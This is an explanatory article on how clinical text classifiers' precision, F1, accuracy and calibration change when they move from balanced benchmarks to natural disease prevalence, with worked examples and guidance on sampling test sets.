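# Clinical text classifiers moved from balanced benchmarks to natural disease prevalence

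## What balanced benchmarks change about clinical text

A clinical text classifier is a model that assigns one or more labels to health-related text, such as a radiology report, a nurse's note, an incident report or a patient's online post. The label may be a diagnosis, a type of incident or a level of severity. Hospitals want these models because much of the information they need, such as how many X-rays showed a fracture last winter, exists only in free text, which is slow to read by hand. Some classifiers are general language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on texts labelled by clinicians. Others are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, that work from written instructions and sometimes a few examples.

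Developers often test these models on balanced datasets, which have about the same number of examples of every class. Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, used one such dataset, Symptom2Disease, to compare a large model with much simpler ones. The dataset has 1,200 short descriptions of symptoms, exactly 50 for each of 24 conditions, so dengue is as common in it as the common cold. Real clinical text is far less balanced. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) had a radiologist check 10,000 real X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital for laterality errors (confusions of left and right). The radiologist found 120, or 1.2%.

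### How a score becomes a label

Olthof, van Ooijen and Cornelissen (2021), in *Deep Learning-Based Natural Language Processing in Radiology*, trained models to decide whether a Dutch X-ray report on an injured limb described a fracture or something else that needed the emergency department. An invented report for such a task might read, "Left wrist, two views. Undisplaced fracture of the distal radius. No dislocation." Its label is *fracture*. A fine-tuned classifier first computes a score between 0 and 1 for the report, say 0.94. The software then flags every report that scores above a decision threshold, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5.

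A harder report might read: "Slight irregularity of the scaphoid. Fracture cannot be excluded; repeat film in ten days." Suppose it scores 0.46. A threshold of 0.4 would flag it, but a threshold of 0.5 would not. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that the threshold should be lower the worse a missed case is compared with a false alarm. With more than two classes, the usual rule is to pick the class with the highest probability and use that probability as the model's confidence. A large language model that works from instructions often writes the label directly, and any confidence figure it adds is also generated text.

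### Two hundred reports

Suppose a hospital tests a fracture classifier on 200 invented reports, half of which truly describe a fracture. Counting the flags gives a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fracture | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

Prevalence is the share of texts that truly belong to a class. Here it is 50% by design; in the test reports of Olthof and colleagues it was 36% for limb injuries and 16% for infiltrates (patches of abnormal density in the lung) on chest scans. Sensitivity, called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 80 of 100. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged texts that are true cases, here 90 of 110, or 82%. F1 is the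 harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two. It is 0.86 for the fracture class and 0.84 for the no-fracture class, and the plain average of these, 0.85, is the macro-F1.

Sensitivity and specificity each use a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so if the hospital added a thousand more reports without a fracture, false alarms would increase and precision would fall, even if the classifier treated each report as before. F1 is calculated from precision, so it would fall too. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 85% here, halfway between the sensitivity and the specificity only because the two classes are the same size. Flores and colleagues therefore warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

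A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the reports it scores near 0.8 describe a fracture. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator groups the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast that gives every patient the same average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. A model's probabilities reflect certain class proportions, called its prior, which usually come from its training data. If fractures become rarer than they are in the prior, fewer than 80% of the reports that score 0.8 will describe one.

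### Why builders balance their data

Unlike a balanced set, a natural-prevalence set keeps the class proportions of the records where the classifier will work. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, built both kinds from one hospital's orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. Their balanced set has 1,000 notes for each of six categories in each language, 18,000 in all. Their natural-prevalence set has 134,979 notes. Hip complaints make up 53.9% of its English notes and spinal complaints 2.85%, while spinal complaints make up 56.4% of its Punjabi notes and hip complaints 4.7%. This imbalance, called label skew, runs in opposite directions in the two languages.

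Given those figures, a researcher might prefer equal classes. A model that answered "hip" to every English note would be right 53.9% of the time at natural prevalence but 16.7% of the time on the balanced set, where favoring one class gives no advantage. Equal classes also give the three languages the same class distribution, and Ali and colleagues say they balanced their set to allow comparison across languages.

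Rarity is a more pressing reason. Weng and colleagues studied three hospital branches, one of which supplied a test set of 1,804 real reports. Only 18 of those reports contained a laterality error, so each error that a model finds or misses changes its sensitivity by more than five percentage points. To get more errors, they manufactured a second test set with 889.

Finding more real cases takes a lot of expert time. In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*, Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that a team of clinical experts needs about 80 hours to annotate 50 discharge summaries. They also report that some categories of stigmatising language have a prevalence of only 1% to 2%. At 1%, annotators would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen notes to collect 100 positive ones, which would take 16,000 hours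 at that rate. Looking for a single category is surely faster than full annotation, but random sampling would still be impractical.

Some builders balance their data to help training. Patel, Davis and colleagues (2024), who extracted symptoms from the clinic notes of people with inflammatory bowel disease, write in *Large language models outperform traditional natural language processing methods* that models "learn best" from roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Olthof and colleagues trained on many different mixes, and their results look more like a trade-off. In the fracture reports, a higher share of positives in training went with higher sensitivity (a correlation of 0.74) and lower specificity (−0.75). Balancing can also reduce computation. *ClinStructor* (2025), which predicts from hospital notes whether a patient will die, reports dropping surviving patients at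 random until they matched the deaths in number, because the extra negatives required too much computation.

The arguments about training don't justify balancing the test set, but *ClinStructor* balances its training, validation and test data. Its main metric is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. That chance doesn't depend on the class mix, so balancing the test set did little harm to the headline number. However, the balanced test doesn't show how many of the alarms on a ward would be false.

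### Proportions and texts

A benchmark can differ from a clinic in its class proportions, in the texts within each class, or in both. Label shift is a change in the proportions alone. If *y* is the true class and *x* is the text, then p(y) is the share of each class, and p(x|y) is the distribution of texts within a class, such as what fracture reports look like. Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, during which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before.

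*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows that a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold will flag the same fraction of each class in the clinic as it did on the benchmark, provided the texts within each class keep the same distribution. This is because the classifier's output depends on the true class only through the text it reads. In the table of 200 reports, the row totals may change, but the classifier will still flag 90% of the fracture row and 20% of the no-fracture row. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, while precision changes and can be calculated from those two figures and the new prevalence.

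Lipton and colleagues call the assumption strong but reasonable for diagnosis, since diseases cause symptoms. It is less reliable for clinical notes, because a clinician decides how to record those symptoms. In an epidemic, a doctor who sees forty similar patients in a day may well write shorter notes or paste the same template into all of them. The texts within the class would then change along with the class proportions.

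Changes in the notes within each class can sharply reduce a classifier's sensitivity even when prevalence barely changes. Patel and colleagues built traditional language-processing tools on notes from one Californian university hospital and tested them at another. Abdominal pain was present in 28% of the test notes at the first hospital and 30.4% at the second, but the tools' sensitivity for it fell from 0.86 to 0.28. Label shift cannot cause this fall because it leaves sensitivity unchanged. The notes differed in two ways. The second hospital had its own templates, and the researchers had trimmed the first hospital's notes to the section on the patient's recent history where they could but left the second hospital's notes whole. The first test set had only 50 notes, about 14 of them positive, so the 0.86 is rough, but no plausible error in it could account for the drop. On the same notes,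 the sensitivity of GPT-4, working from instructions, fell from 0.93 to 0.88.

### How balancing changes the texts

Balancing a benchmark can change the kind of texts in each class, depending on the method. *ClinStructor* drops surplus negatives at random, so the remaining survivors are a representative sample of all the survivors, and only the class proportions change.

To find enough notes of the rarer class, Patel and colleagues used software to pick out likely candidates from the whole collection, then annotated those. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* combines 100 randomly chosen notes with notes that contain set keywords such as "Agent Orange", so that experts read fewer irrelevant notes. Both methods save a great deal of labour, but they favour notes that use wording the software already recognises. A note that describes a patient's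 pain as "still doubled over after meals" may never reach the dataset.

Other balanced benchmarks draw each class from a different source. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) used a balanced set of about 232,000 Reddit posts, with the suicidal posts from a forum about suicide and the others from a forum for teenagers. Most of the suicidal posts state the intention openly. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on these posts, found 96.7% of the suicidal ones in the Reddit test data. It found 88.5% of another 1,605 posts that carry the same label but express suicidal thoughts only indirectly. The indirectness probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because a language model wrote those 1,605 posts and they are about two and a half times as long as the Reddit ones.

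Weng and colleagues made their 889 errors by reversing one "left" or "right" in each of 889 correct reports. They caution that errors made this way may all be obvious, and that a good score on them does not guarantee a good result on real reports.

The most common change, and probably the least visible, is that builders leave out unclear cases. The scaphoid report above, in which a fracture "cannot be excluded", is hard to assign to either class, so a builder who needs a fixed number of clear examples of each has good reason to skip it. Such reports are not rare. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) gives two prevalences for each finding in a sample of American radiology reports, one that counts only definite mentions and one that adds uncertain ones, and the second is higher for nearly every finding. Ali and colleagues removed low-information records before building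 either of their sets, so even their natural-prevalence notes are somewhat tidier than the hospital's original records.

Experts also find these cases hard. When Scroggins and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark stigmatising language in 1,771 obstetric notes, the two agreed 72% of the time before discussion, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive language rather than clinical text, classifiers did much worse on texts that annotators had disagreed about. On the most disputed texts, even the best choice of training data gave an F1 of only 0.574. Scores on a test without such texts are high partly because the hard examples are missing. This may partly explain the high scores on Symptom2Disease. Nobody has documented where its descriptions came from, and each is only 12 to 55 words long. In Ahmed's tests, a classifier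 that only weighs words and word pairs got 98.75% of them right, beating a fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters. Ahmed concludes that a benchmark like this cannot show what a larger model adds, and calls for tests on longer, real clinical text.

For someone deciding whether to buy or deploy a classifier, the first question about a good balanced score is how the builders got equal classes. If they drew each class at random from records like the clinic's own, the sensitivity and specificity should hold, and the clinic needs only its own prevalence to work out what share of its flags will be false. If they searched by keyword, took each class from a different source, wrote the cases themselves or set doubtful ones aside, the sensitivity is also in doubt and can't be calculated from the balanced score.

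## Calculating what a balanced-set score becomes at the real prevalence

A classifier's precision can be forecast from its sensitivity, its specificity, and how common the condition is in the notes it will read. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 notes, of which 100 (1%) are true cases. It flags 90 of the 100, along with 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 notes. A clinician reviewing the flagged notes therefore reads 585 to find 90 true cases, a precision of 15%. On a balanced set of 10,000 notes, the same classifier flags 4,500 true cases and only 250 non-cases, for a precision of 95%.

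The same count at four prevalences, always for 10,000 notes, gives:

| Prevalence | True cases flagged | Non-cases flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 0.92 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 66.7% | 0.77 | 94.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 0.26 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | 0.07 | 95.0% | 99.8% |

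As a formula:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all notes that are true cases and get flagged, and the bracket adds the share that are non-cases and get flagged. The false-positive rate, 1 − specificity, is 5% here.

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. The ratio of true to false flags equals the ratio of cases to non-cases, multiplied by sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For this classifier the multiplier is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so with one case for every 99 non-cases, it gives 18 true flags for every 99 false ones. When a condition is rare, precision is therefore roughly proportional to prevalence.

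*A Comprehensive Review of Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Major Mental and Neurological Disorders* (Mansourian, Khademi and Marateb, 2021) warns about balanced data, using the example of a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its precision would be 95% on data like one dataset in the review, which had 3,549 suicidal posts and 3,652 others, but 15% at a prevalence of 1%, about that of schizophrenia worldwide.

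Precision matters here because it is the share of flagged notes that are true cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true outcome, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction, whereas precision is conditional on the prediction. *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials of Medical Decision Support Systems* says that sensitivity and specificity "have no practical value for doctors". That goes too far, because a doctor has to start from those two figures to work out the precision on her own ward.

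Accuracy does not reflect any of this. It is sensitivity weighted by prevalence plus specificity weighted by one minus prevalence, so it approaches specificity as cases become rare, however many cases the classifier misses. At 1% prevalence the classifier's accuracy is 95%, while software that flagged nobody would reach 99%. Brabec and Machlica (2018) report in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that several published methods had lower accuracy than a rule that always picks the more common class.

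Brabec and Machlica also show how to correct precision using the counts from a test. Their method multiplies the true positives by the ratio of real prevalence to test prevalence, multiplies the false positives by the same ratio for the non-cases, and recomputes precision. The table of 200 reports in the previous section had 90 true positives and 20 false positives, for a precision of 82%. If fractures made up 5% of the hospital's reports, the adjusted counts would be 9 true positives and 38 false positives, and precision would be 9/47, or 19%. The method also works on unbalanced test sets if the class mix is known.

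Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on financial data, where official calendars show which detections are genuine. Their detector scanned share-index futures for the price jumps that follow scheduled economic announcements. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, where every candidate was a real announcement, its precision was 1.00. On the first Fridays of each month, where 82% were real, it was 0.91. Carrying over the average of those two figures would give an expected precision of 0.955 on a third pool of dates, where prevalence was 10.5%. The measured precision there was 0.183, close to the formula's 0.177.

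That test was easier than a real forecast would be, because Huang and colleagues used the detector's sensitivity in the third pool. With the sensitivity from the Federal Reserve dates, 0.90, the formula would have given 0.23, which is still far closer to the observed value than 0.955. They also point out that validation at a prevalence near 100% gives almost no information about the false-positive rate, because there are hardly any non-cases. A balanced set is much better for estimating that rate, since half of it is non-cases.

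### Working backwards from the precision a clinic needs

A clinic can also start from the precision it would tolerate and solve for the specificity:

1 − specificity = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

For at least half of a classifier's flags to be correct at 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, its false-positive rate can be at most 0.90 × (1/99), or 0.91%, which means a specificity of at least about 99.1%. A precision of 80% requires a specificity of about 99.8%. At 0.2% prevalence, even 50% precision requires about 99.8%. Raising sensitivity helps much less. At 1% prevalence and the original classifier's 95% specificity, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 15% to 17%.

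The same formula can show when performance targets are incompatible. Mansourian and colleagues suggest that a reliable diagnostic system should have a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%, and that no more than 5% of its positive results should be false. A system that only just meets the first two targets meets the third only if at least about 54% of patients have the disorder. At 1% prevalence, a system with 80% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.96% to meet the third target.

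Papers often report precision and recall but not specificity. For two classes, specificity can be calculated from precision, recall and the test set's prevalence by inverting the formula for precision. On a balanced set, a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.947 give a specificity of 95%, or a false-positive rate of 5%.

The F1 score on a balanced set is not enough to calculate a classifier's precision at the real prevalence. Suppose two classifiers both have an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set, one with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, the other with a sensitivity of 82.6% and a specificity of 99%. At 1% prevalence, the first has a precision of 8% and the second 45%.

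### More than two classes

With several classes, one specificity no longer describes the errors, because a text can go wrong in more than one direction. The full confusion table still does. Suppose a hospital sorts its incident reports into falls, medication errors and patient mix-ups (care meant for someone else), and has tested a classifier on 100 invented reports of each kind:

| True class | Labelled fall | Labelled medication error | Labelled mix-up |
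|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Medication error | 4 | 86 | 10 |
| Mix-up | 2 | 10 | 88 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into rates: 4% of falls, for example, get the label "mix-up". Now suppose that 60% of the hospital's real reports are falls, 38% are medication errors and 2% are mix-ups. Multiplying each row of rates by its class's share, and then by 10,000 reports, gives the table to expect in use:

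| True class | Labelled fall | Labelled medication error | Labelled mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall (6,000) | 5,400 | 360 | 240 |
| Medication error (3,800) | 152 | 3,268 | 380 |
| Mix-up (200) | 4 | 20 | 176 |

Opitz (2024) calls this operation prevalence scaling in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Only 176 of the 796 reports labelled as mix-ups are mix-ups, a precision of 22%.

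| Class | Recall, both sets | Precision, balanced | Precision, in use | F1, balanced | F1, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 90% | 94% | 97% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Medication error | 86% | 84% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mix-up | 88% | 86% | 22% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Plain average | 88% | 88% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Scores for the two common classes improve slightly, while the rare class's score drops sharply. Macro-F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.72, entirely because the classifier mistakes one class for another. Accuracy rises from 88.0% to 88.4%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss the decline. Opitz shows that a change in class proportions can shift precision averaged over n classes by almost 1 − 1/n, which is nearly two thirds for three classes.

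He also warns that some papers compute macro-F1 differently, as the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. In this example that version falls only to 0.78, so anyone comparing a forecast with a published figure should check which version the paper used.

When a many-class problem is treated as a series of yes-or-no questions, the false-positive rate for one class can change with the mix of the other classes. On the balanced set, the classifier labels 14 of the 200 reports that are not mix-ups as mix-ups, a false-positive rate of 7%. In use, the rate is 620 of 9,800, or 6.3%, because falls make up a larger share of the other reports than in the balanced set, and the classifier mislabels falls as mix-ups less often than it does medication errors. In a hospital where medication errors made up 60% of reports and falls 38%, the rate would be 7.7% and the precision 19%.

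The same thing can happen unnoticed in a two-class task. "No fracture" covers normal films, old healed fractures, sprains and arthritis, and a classifier probably makes more errors on some of these than on others. If their proportions differ between the benchmark and the clinic, the specificity will change even though the reports within each subtype are unchanged. A developer who records the subtypes can give each one its own row in the table and reweight them all.

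### Which measures stay fixed and which move

Some of the usual measures also change under this scaling, while others don't. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an invented example with 100 positive cases and either 100 or 1,900 negative ones. Each class's scores come from the same distribution in both versions, so label shift is the only difference. In the table below, AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. The two accuracy rows follow from the example's counts.

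| Measure | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 68% | 68% | Counts only true cases |
| Specificity | 96% | 96% | Counts only non-cases |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 82% | Averages the two rates above with equal weights |
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.934 | Compares one random case with one random non-case |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% | Pools flags from both classes |
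| F1 | 0.79 | 0.56 | Contains precision |
| Accuracy | 82% | 94.6% | Weights each class by its share |
| AUPRC | 0.918 | 0.463 | Averages precision over thresholds |
| ECE | Near 0 if calibrated here | Higher | The same score now means a lower chance of being a case |

Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes, and Opitz shows that it equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every class were equally common. Plain accuracy on a balanced benchmark is therefore a balanced accuracy. In the clinic, the score still estimates balanced accuracy, but it doesn't predict the share of labels that will be correct.

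The difference between the two areas is clearest in their formulas. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all texts scoring above t]

Here t runs over the scores of the true cases, and FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t. The AUROC formula contains only quantities computed within a single class. The AUPRC formula also includes the share of negatives and the share of all texts above the threshold, which both depend on the class mix. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.463 at 5% prevalence is more than nine times chance, while 0.918 at 50% is less than twice chance.

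AUPRC does not always change much with prevalence. *Machine Learning Electronic Health Record Identification of Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* reports that a classifier of clinical notes kept an AUPRC above 0.80 across very different prevalences. Its AUPRC differed detectably from its value at the starting prevalence of 8% only when prevalence was below 4% or above 50%. The likely reason is the classifier's extremely low false-positive rate. At its strictest threshold it had a precision of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.70, which at 8% prevalence implies a false-positive rate of about 0.25%. By the formula, its precision would still be 92% at 4% prevalence and 74% at 1%.

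If a model is calibrated on a balanced set, the texts that score 0.8 include four cases for every non-case. At 10% prevalence, non-cases are nine times as common relative to cases, so the ratio becomes four to nine and only 31% of those texts are cases. ECE may rise much less than this gap suggests, because most texts at low prevalence score near zero, where the error is small. ECE can therefore look tolerable even when the scores of the flagged texts are badly wrong.

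Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, found the same division among metrics in 30 medical image tasks. They tested each model on a balanced set, then on subsets of a held-out pool in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without adjustment, accuracy differed from its balanced value by up to 0.18 and F1 by up to 0.46, and calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Balanced accuracy and AUROC stayed stable. The same arithmetic applies to text classifiers because it does not depend on the kind of input.

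### How a small error in specificity grows

All these forecasts assume that the texts within each class are the same in the clinic as on the benchmark. They also assume that the benchmark has measured the error rates precisely. The specificity is where both assumptions matter most, because at low prevalence the formula multiplies the false-positive rate by almost the whole collection of notes. With the sensitivity held at 90%:

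| Specificity | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 93% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 15% |
| 97% | 97% | 23% |
| 99% | 99% | 48% |

Across these rows, the balanced precision changes by six percentage points, while the precision at 1% prevalence more than quadruples. A six-point error in sensitivity has a much smaller effect. If the true sensitivity were 84% instead of 90%, the forecast precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 15.4% to 14.5%.

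Balanced test sets are often too small to estimate specificity precisely. If a classifier wrongly flags five of 100 non-cases, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%, and its forecast precision at 1% prevalence runs from 8% to 30%. Even a test with no false positives leaves precision uncertain. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3% would correctly classify all 100 non-cases about one time in twenty, and its precision at 1% prevalence would be 23%.

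Rounding alone can leave the precision at the real prevalence uncertain. The arthritis study reports a specificity of 1.00 at its strictest threshold, which could mean anything from 99.5% to 100%. At 1% prevalence, the precision could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

With several classes, the same problem affects individual cells of the confusion matrix. In the incident-report example, each fall in the balanced test represents 60 falls in use. If the classifier had labelled one more of the test falls "mix-up", the forecast would have had 60 more false mix-ups, against only 176 true ones. An empty cell is riskier still, because the forecast for that error is then zero even if the error can occur.

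Ananda-Rajah, Martinez and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitating Surveillance of Pulmonary Invasive Mold Diseases in Patients with Haematological Malignancies*, forecast how precise a clinical text classifier would be at lower prevalences than in their test sample. The classifier flags CT scan reports that suggest a mould infection, a dangerous complication in people with blood cancers. They tested it on 449 reports from three Australian hospitals. Physicians had judged 257 of the reports suspicious, a far higher share than routine scanning would yield. The classifier flagged 90% of the suspicious reports and left 77% of the others unflagged, so its precision on the sample was 84%. The researchers forecast that precision would be 17% at a prevalence of 5%, 30% at 10% and 49% at 20%.

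The 95% confidence interval for the specificity ran from 70% to 82%, so the 17% forecast could be anywhere from roughly 14% to 21%. That range is narrow enough to plan with, partly because the classifier already flags almost a quarter of the non-cases, so a few points of specificity either way change the forecast proportionally less than they would for a more specific classifier. The researchers also kept reports with equivocal wording and counted them as suspicious, so the specificity was measured on a test set that included unclear cases.

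Their choice of prevalence is more doubtful. They describe the 5%, 10% and 20% as prevalences of the infection, but their sensitivity and specificity refer to reports that physicians found suspicious, so the formula needs the share of reports that are suspicious. That share may well be higher than the share of patients with the infection, since one patient can have several suspicious scans and some patients without the infection have them too. A clinic that copies the calculation should measure prevalence, sensitivity and specificity all per report or all per patient.

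A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not correct for a benchmark whose non-cases are too easy. For example, the benchmark for the classifier with 95% specificity might have left out reports that said a fracture "cannot be excluded" when none was present. If such reports make up 5% of the clinic's non-cases and the classifier flags 60% of them, its false-positive rate in the clinic is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60%, or 7.75%. At 1% prevalence, precision is then 10.5% instead of the forecast 15.4%, and the clinician reads about 860 flagged reports instead of 585 to find 90 fractures. The benchmark's counts could not have predicted this increase because the benchmark contained none of these reports.

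## Building and scoring a test set at natural prevalence

Benchmark results can't predict how a classifier will perform on kinds of report that the benchmark left out, so a hospital eventually has to label a sample of its own notes. At 1% prevalence, it would need to label about 10,000 random notes to find 100 true cases, and even 100 cases give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the classifier finds 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 95%.

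### A plain random sample

The simplest design is to take every text from a fixed period, or a random sample from a longer one. Both methods keep unclear reports, templated reports and the different kinds of non-case in their usual proportions. A longer period is safer, because X-ray reports from one icy week would include too many wrist fractures.

The Leiden part of *Machine Learning Electronic Health Record Identification of Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* used a random sample of 3,000 of the 11,786 patients newly referred to a rheumatology clinic. A clinician labelled each patient in the sample from up to a year of notes, and the researchers set aside 1,000 of them for testing. Only 84 of the 1,000 had rheumatoid arthritis. At its strictest threshold, the classifier flagged 60 of the 84, a sensitivity of 71% (interval about 60% to 81%), and four of the other 916. The paper reports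 these counts as well as a rounded specificity, so readers can calculate a false-positive rate of 0.44% (interval about 0.12% to 1.1%). In a clinic where 1% of patients had the disease, the forecast precision would be 62%, but the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would allow anything from 39% to 86%.

A test set sampled at natural prevalence reflects only the population it came from. The researchers also ran the classifier on all 23,300 patients in the clinic's records, including people who first came before 2011. At the strict threshold it flagged 12.3% of them, compared with 6.4% of the test patients. At a more inclusive threshold it flagged 27.7%, compared with 10.4%. Rheumatoid arthritis is a lifelong disease, so it may be more common among long-standing patients than among new referrals. The classifier may also raise more false alarms on older or longer records. Nobody labelled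 those patients, so we can't tell from the test results which explanation is right.

### An enriched sample with weights

Annotators can save time by reading more of the notes that are likely to be cases, as long as each note is then weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a keyword search matches 500 of 10,000 notes, and annotators read all 500 along with a random 500 of the other 9,500. Each matching note then counts once, and each of the other notes they read counts 19 times.

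Suppose 90 of the matching notes are cases, and one of the others is. Prevalence in the raw sample is 9.1%. In the weighted estimate, the one case among the other notes counts as 19, which gives 90 + 19 = 109 cases in 10,000 notes, or 1.1%. If the classifier found 85 of the 90 and missed that one, its unweighted sensitivity would be 85/91, or 93%, but its weighted sensitivity would be 85/109, or 78%. That single note lowers the estimate by 15 points, so weighted results need wide confidence intervals.

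The weights work only if every note had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A set made up entirely of keyword matches fails this condition because notes without the keywords could not have been selected, and weighting can't make up for their absence. Weighting by class has a similar limit. Flores and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the distribution of texts within each class.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged notes separately

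If the classifier is already running, its flags can guide the sampling. For example, if it has flagged 600 of 10,000 notes, annotators could read 200 of the flagged notes and 400 of the unflagged ones.

| Group | Notes | Notes read | Cases among them | Estimated cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 180 |
| Unflagged | 9,400 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 47 |

The classifier's precision is 30%. The estimated total is 227 cases, a prevalence of 2.3%, and the estimated sensitivity is 180/227, or 79%. The classifier left about 9,353 of the 9,773 non-cases unflagged, so its specificity is about 95.7%.

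The estimate of 47 missed cases comes from two positive notes in a sample of 400. The exact 95% interval for that proportion is 0.06% to 1.8%, or 6 to about 169 missed cases, so sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 52% to 97%. Uncertainty about the flagged notes alone would give a much narrower range, about 75% to 82%.

Reading 600 notes at random would have estimated sensitivity almost as well. Such a sample would contain about 14 cases, and if the classifier found 11 of them, the interval would run from 49% to 95%. Sampling by flag mainly improves the estimate of precision, which has an interval of about 24% to 37% here. A random sample would include only about 36 flagged notes, giving an interval of 16% to 48%.

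To narrow the interval for sensitivity, annotators have to read more unflagged notes. If they read 1,600 and found eight cases, the interval would shrink to about 66% to 90%. Even if they found no cases in 400 notes, the 95% upper limit on the rate of missed cases would be about 3/400, which still leaves room for 70 missed cases. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the sample from itself, can also mislead. With two cases among 400 notes, about one redraw in seven would contain neither and give a sensitivity of 100%.

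Annotators should read the notes in mixed order without seeing the flags, since a flag might sway them on a doubtful report. The analyst can reuse the labelled notes to test another classifier if they keep the weights, which are 3 for a flagged note and 23.5 for an unflagged one.

### Keeping training and test data apart

The data should be split by patient. Splitting by note can put a patient's Monday note in the training set and their Tuesday note in the test set, and the classifier may then recognise that patient's drug list or the surgeon's phrasing. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data.

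The split should usually be by date as well, with older notes used for training and the most recent for testing. A random split tests the model on notes much like those it was trained on, and Van Calster and colleagues class it as internal validation. Later notes bring in new templates, new staff and any change in the class mix, so they are closer to the notes the classifier will be used on.

Copied text can leak between the training and test sets under either kind of split, because clinicians paste yesterday's note into today's and departments reuse whole paragraphs. Near-identical texts that appear in both sets should be removed from the training set, since removing them from the test set would change the mix it is supposed to preserve. Copies within the test set can stay if the clinic will really receive them, but several versions of one patient's note are not independent evidence, so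 any bootstrap should resample patients rather than notes.

The test set must never be balanced, so the safe order is to split the data first and then balance only the training portion. If a developer duplicates rare cases before splitting, copies of the same note end up in both sets, and the classifier is tested on notes it was trained on. Dropping surplus non-cases from the test set, as *ClinStructor* did, removes most of the notes that could cause false alarms.

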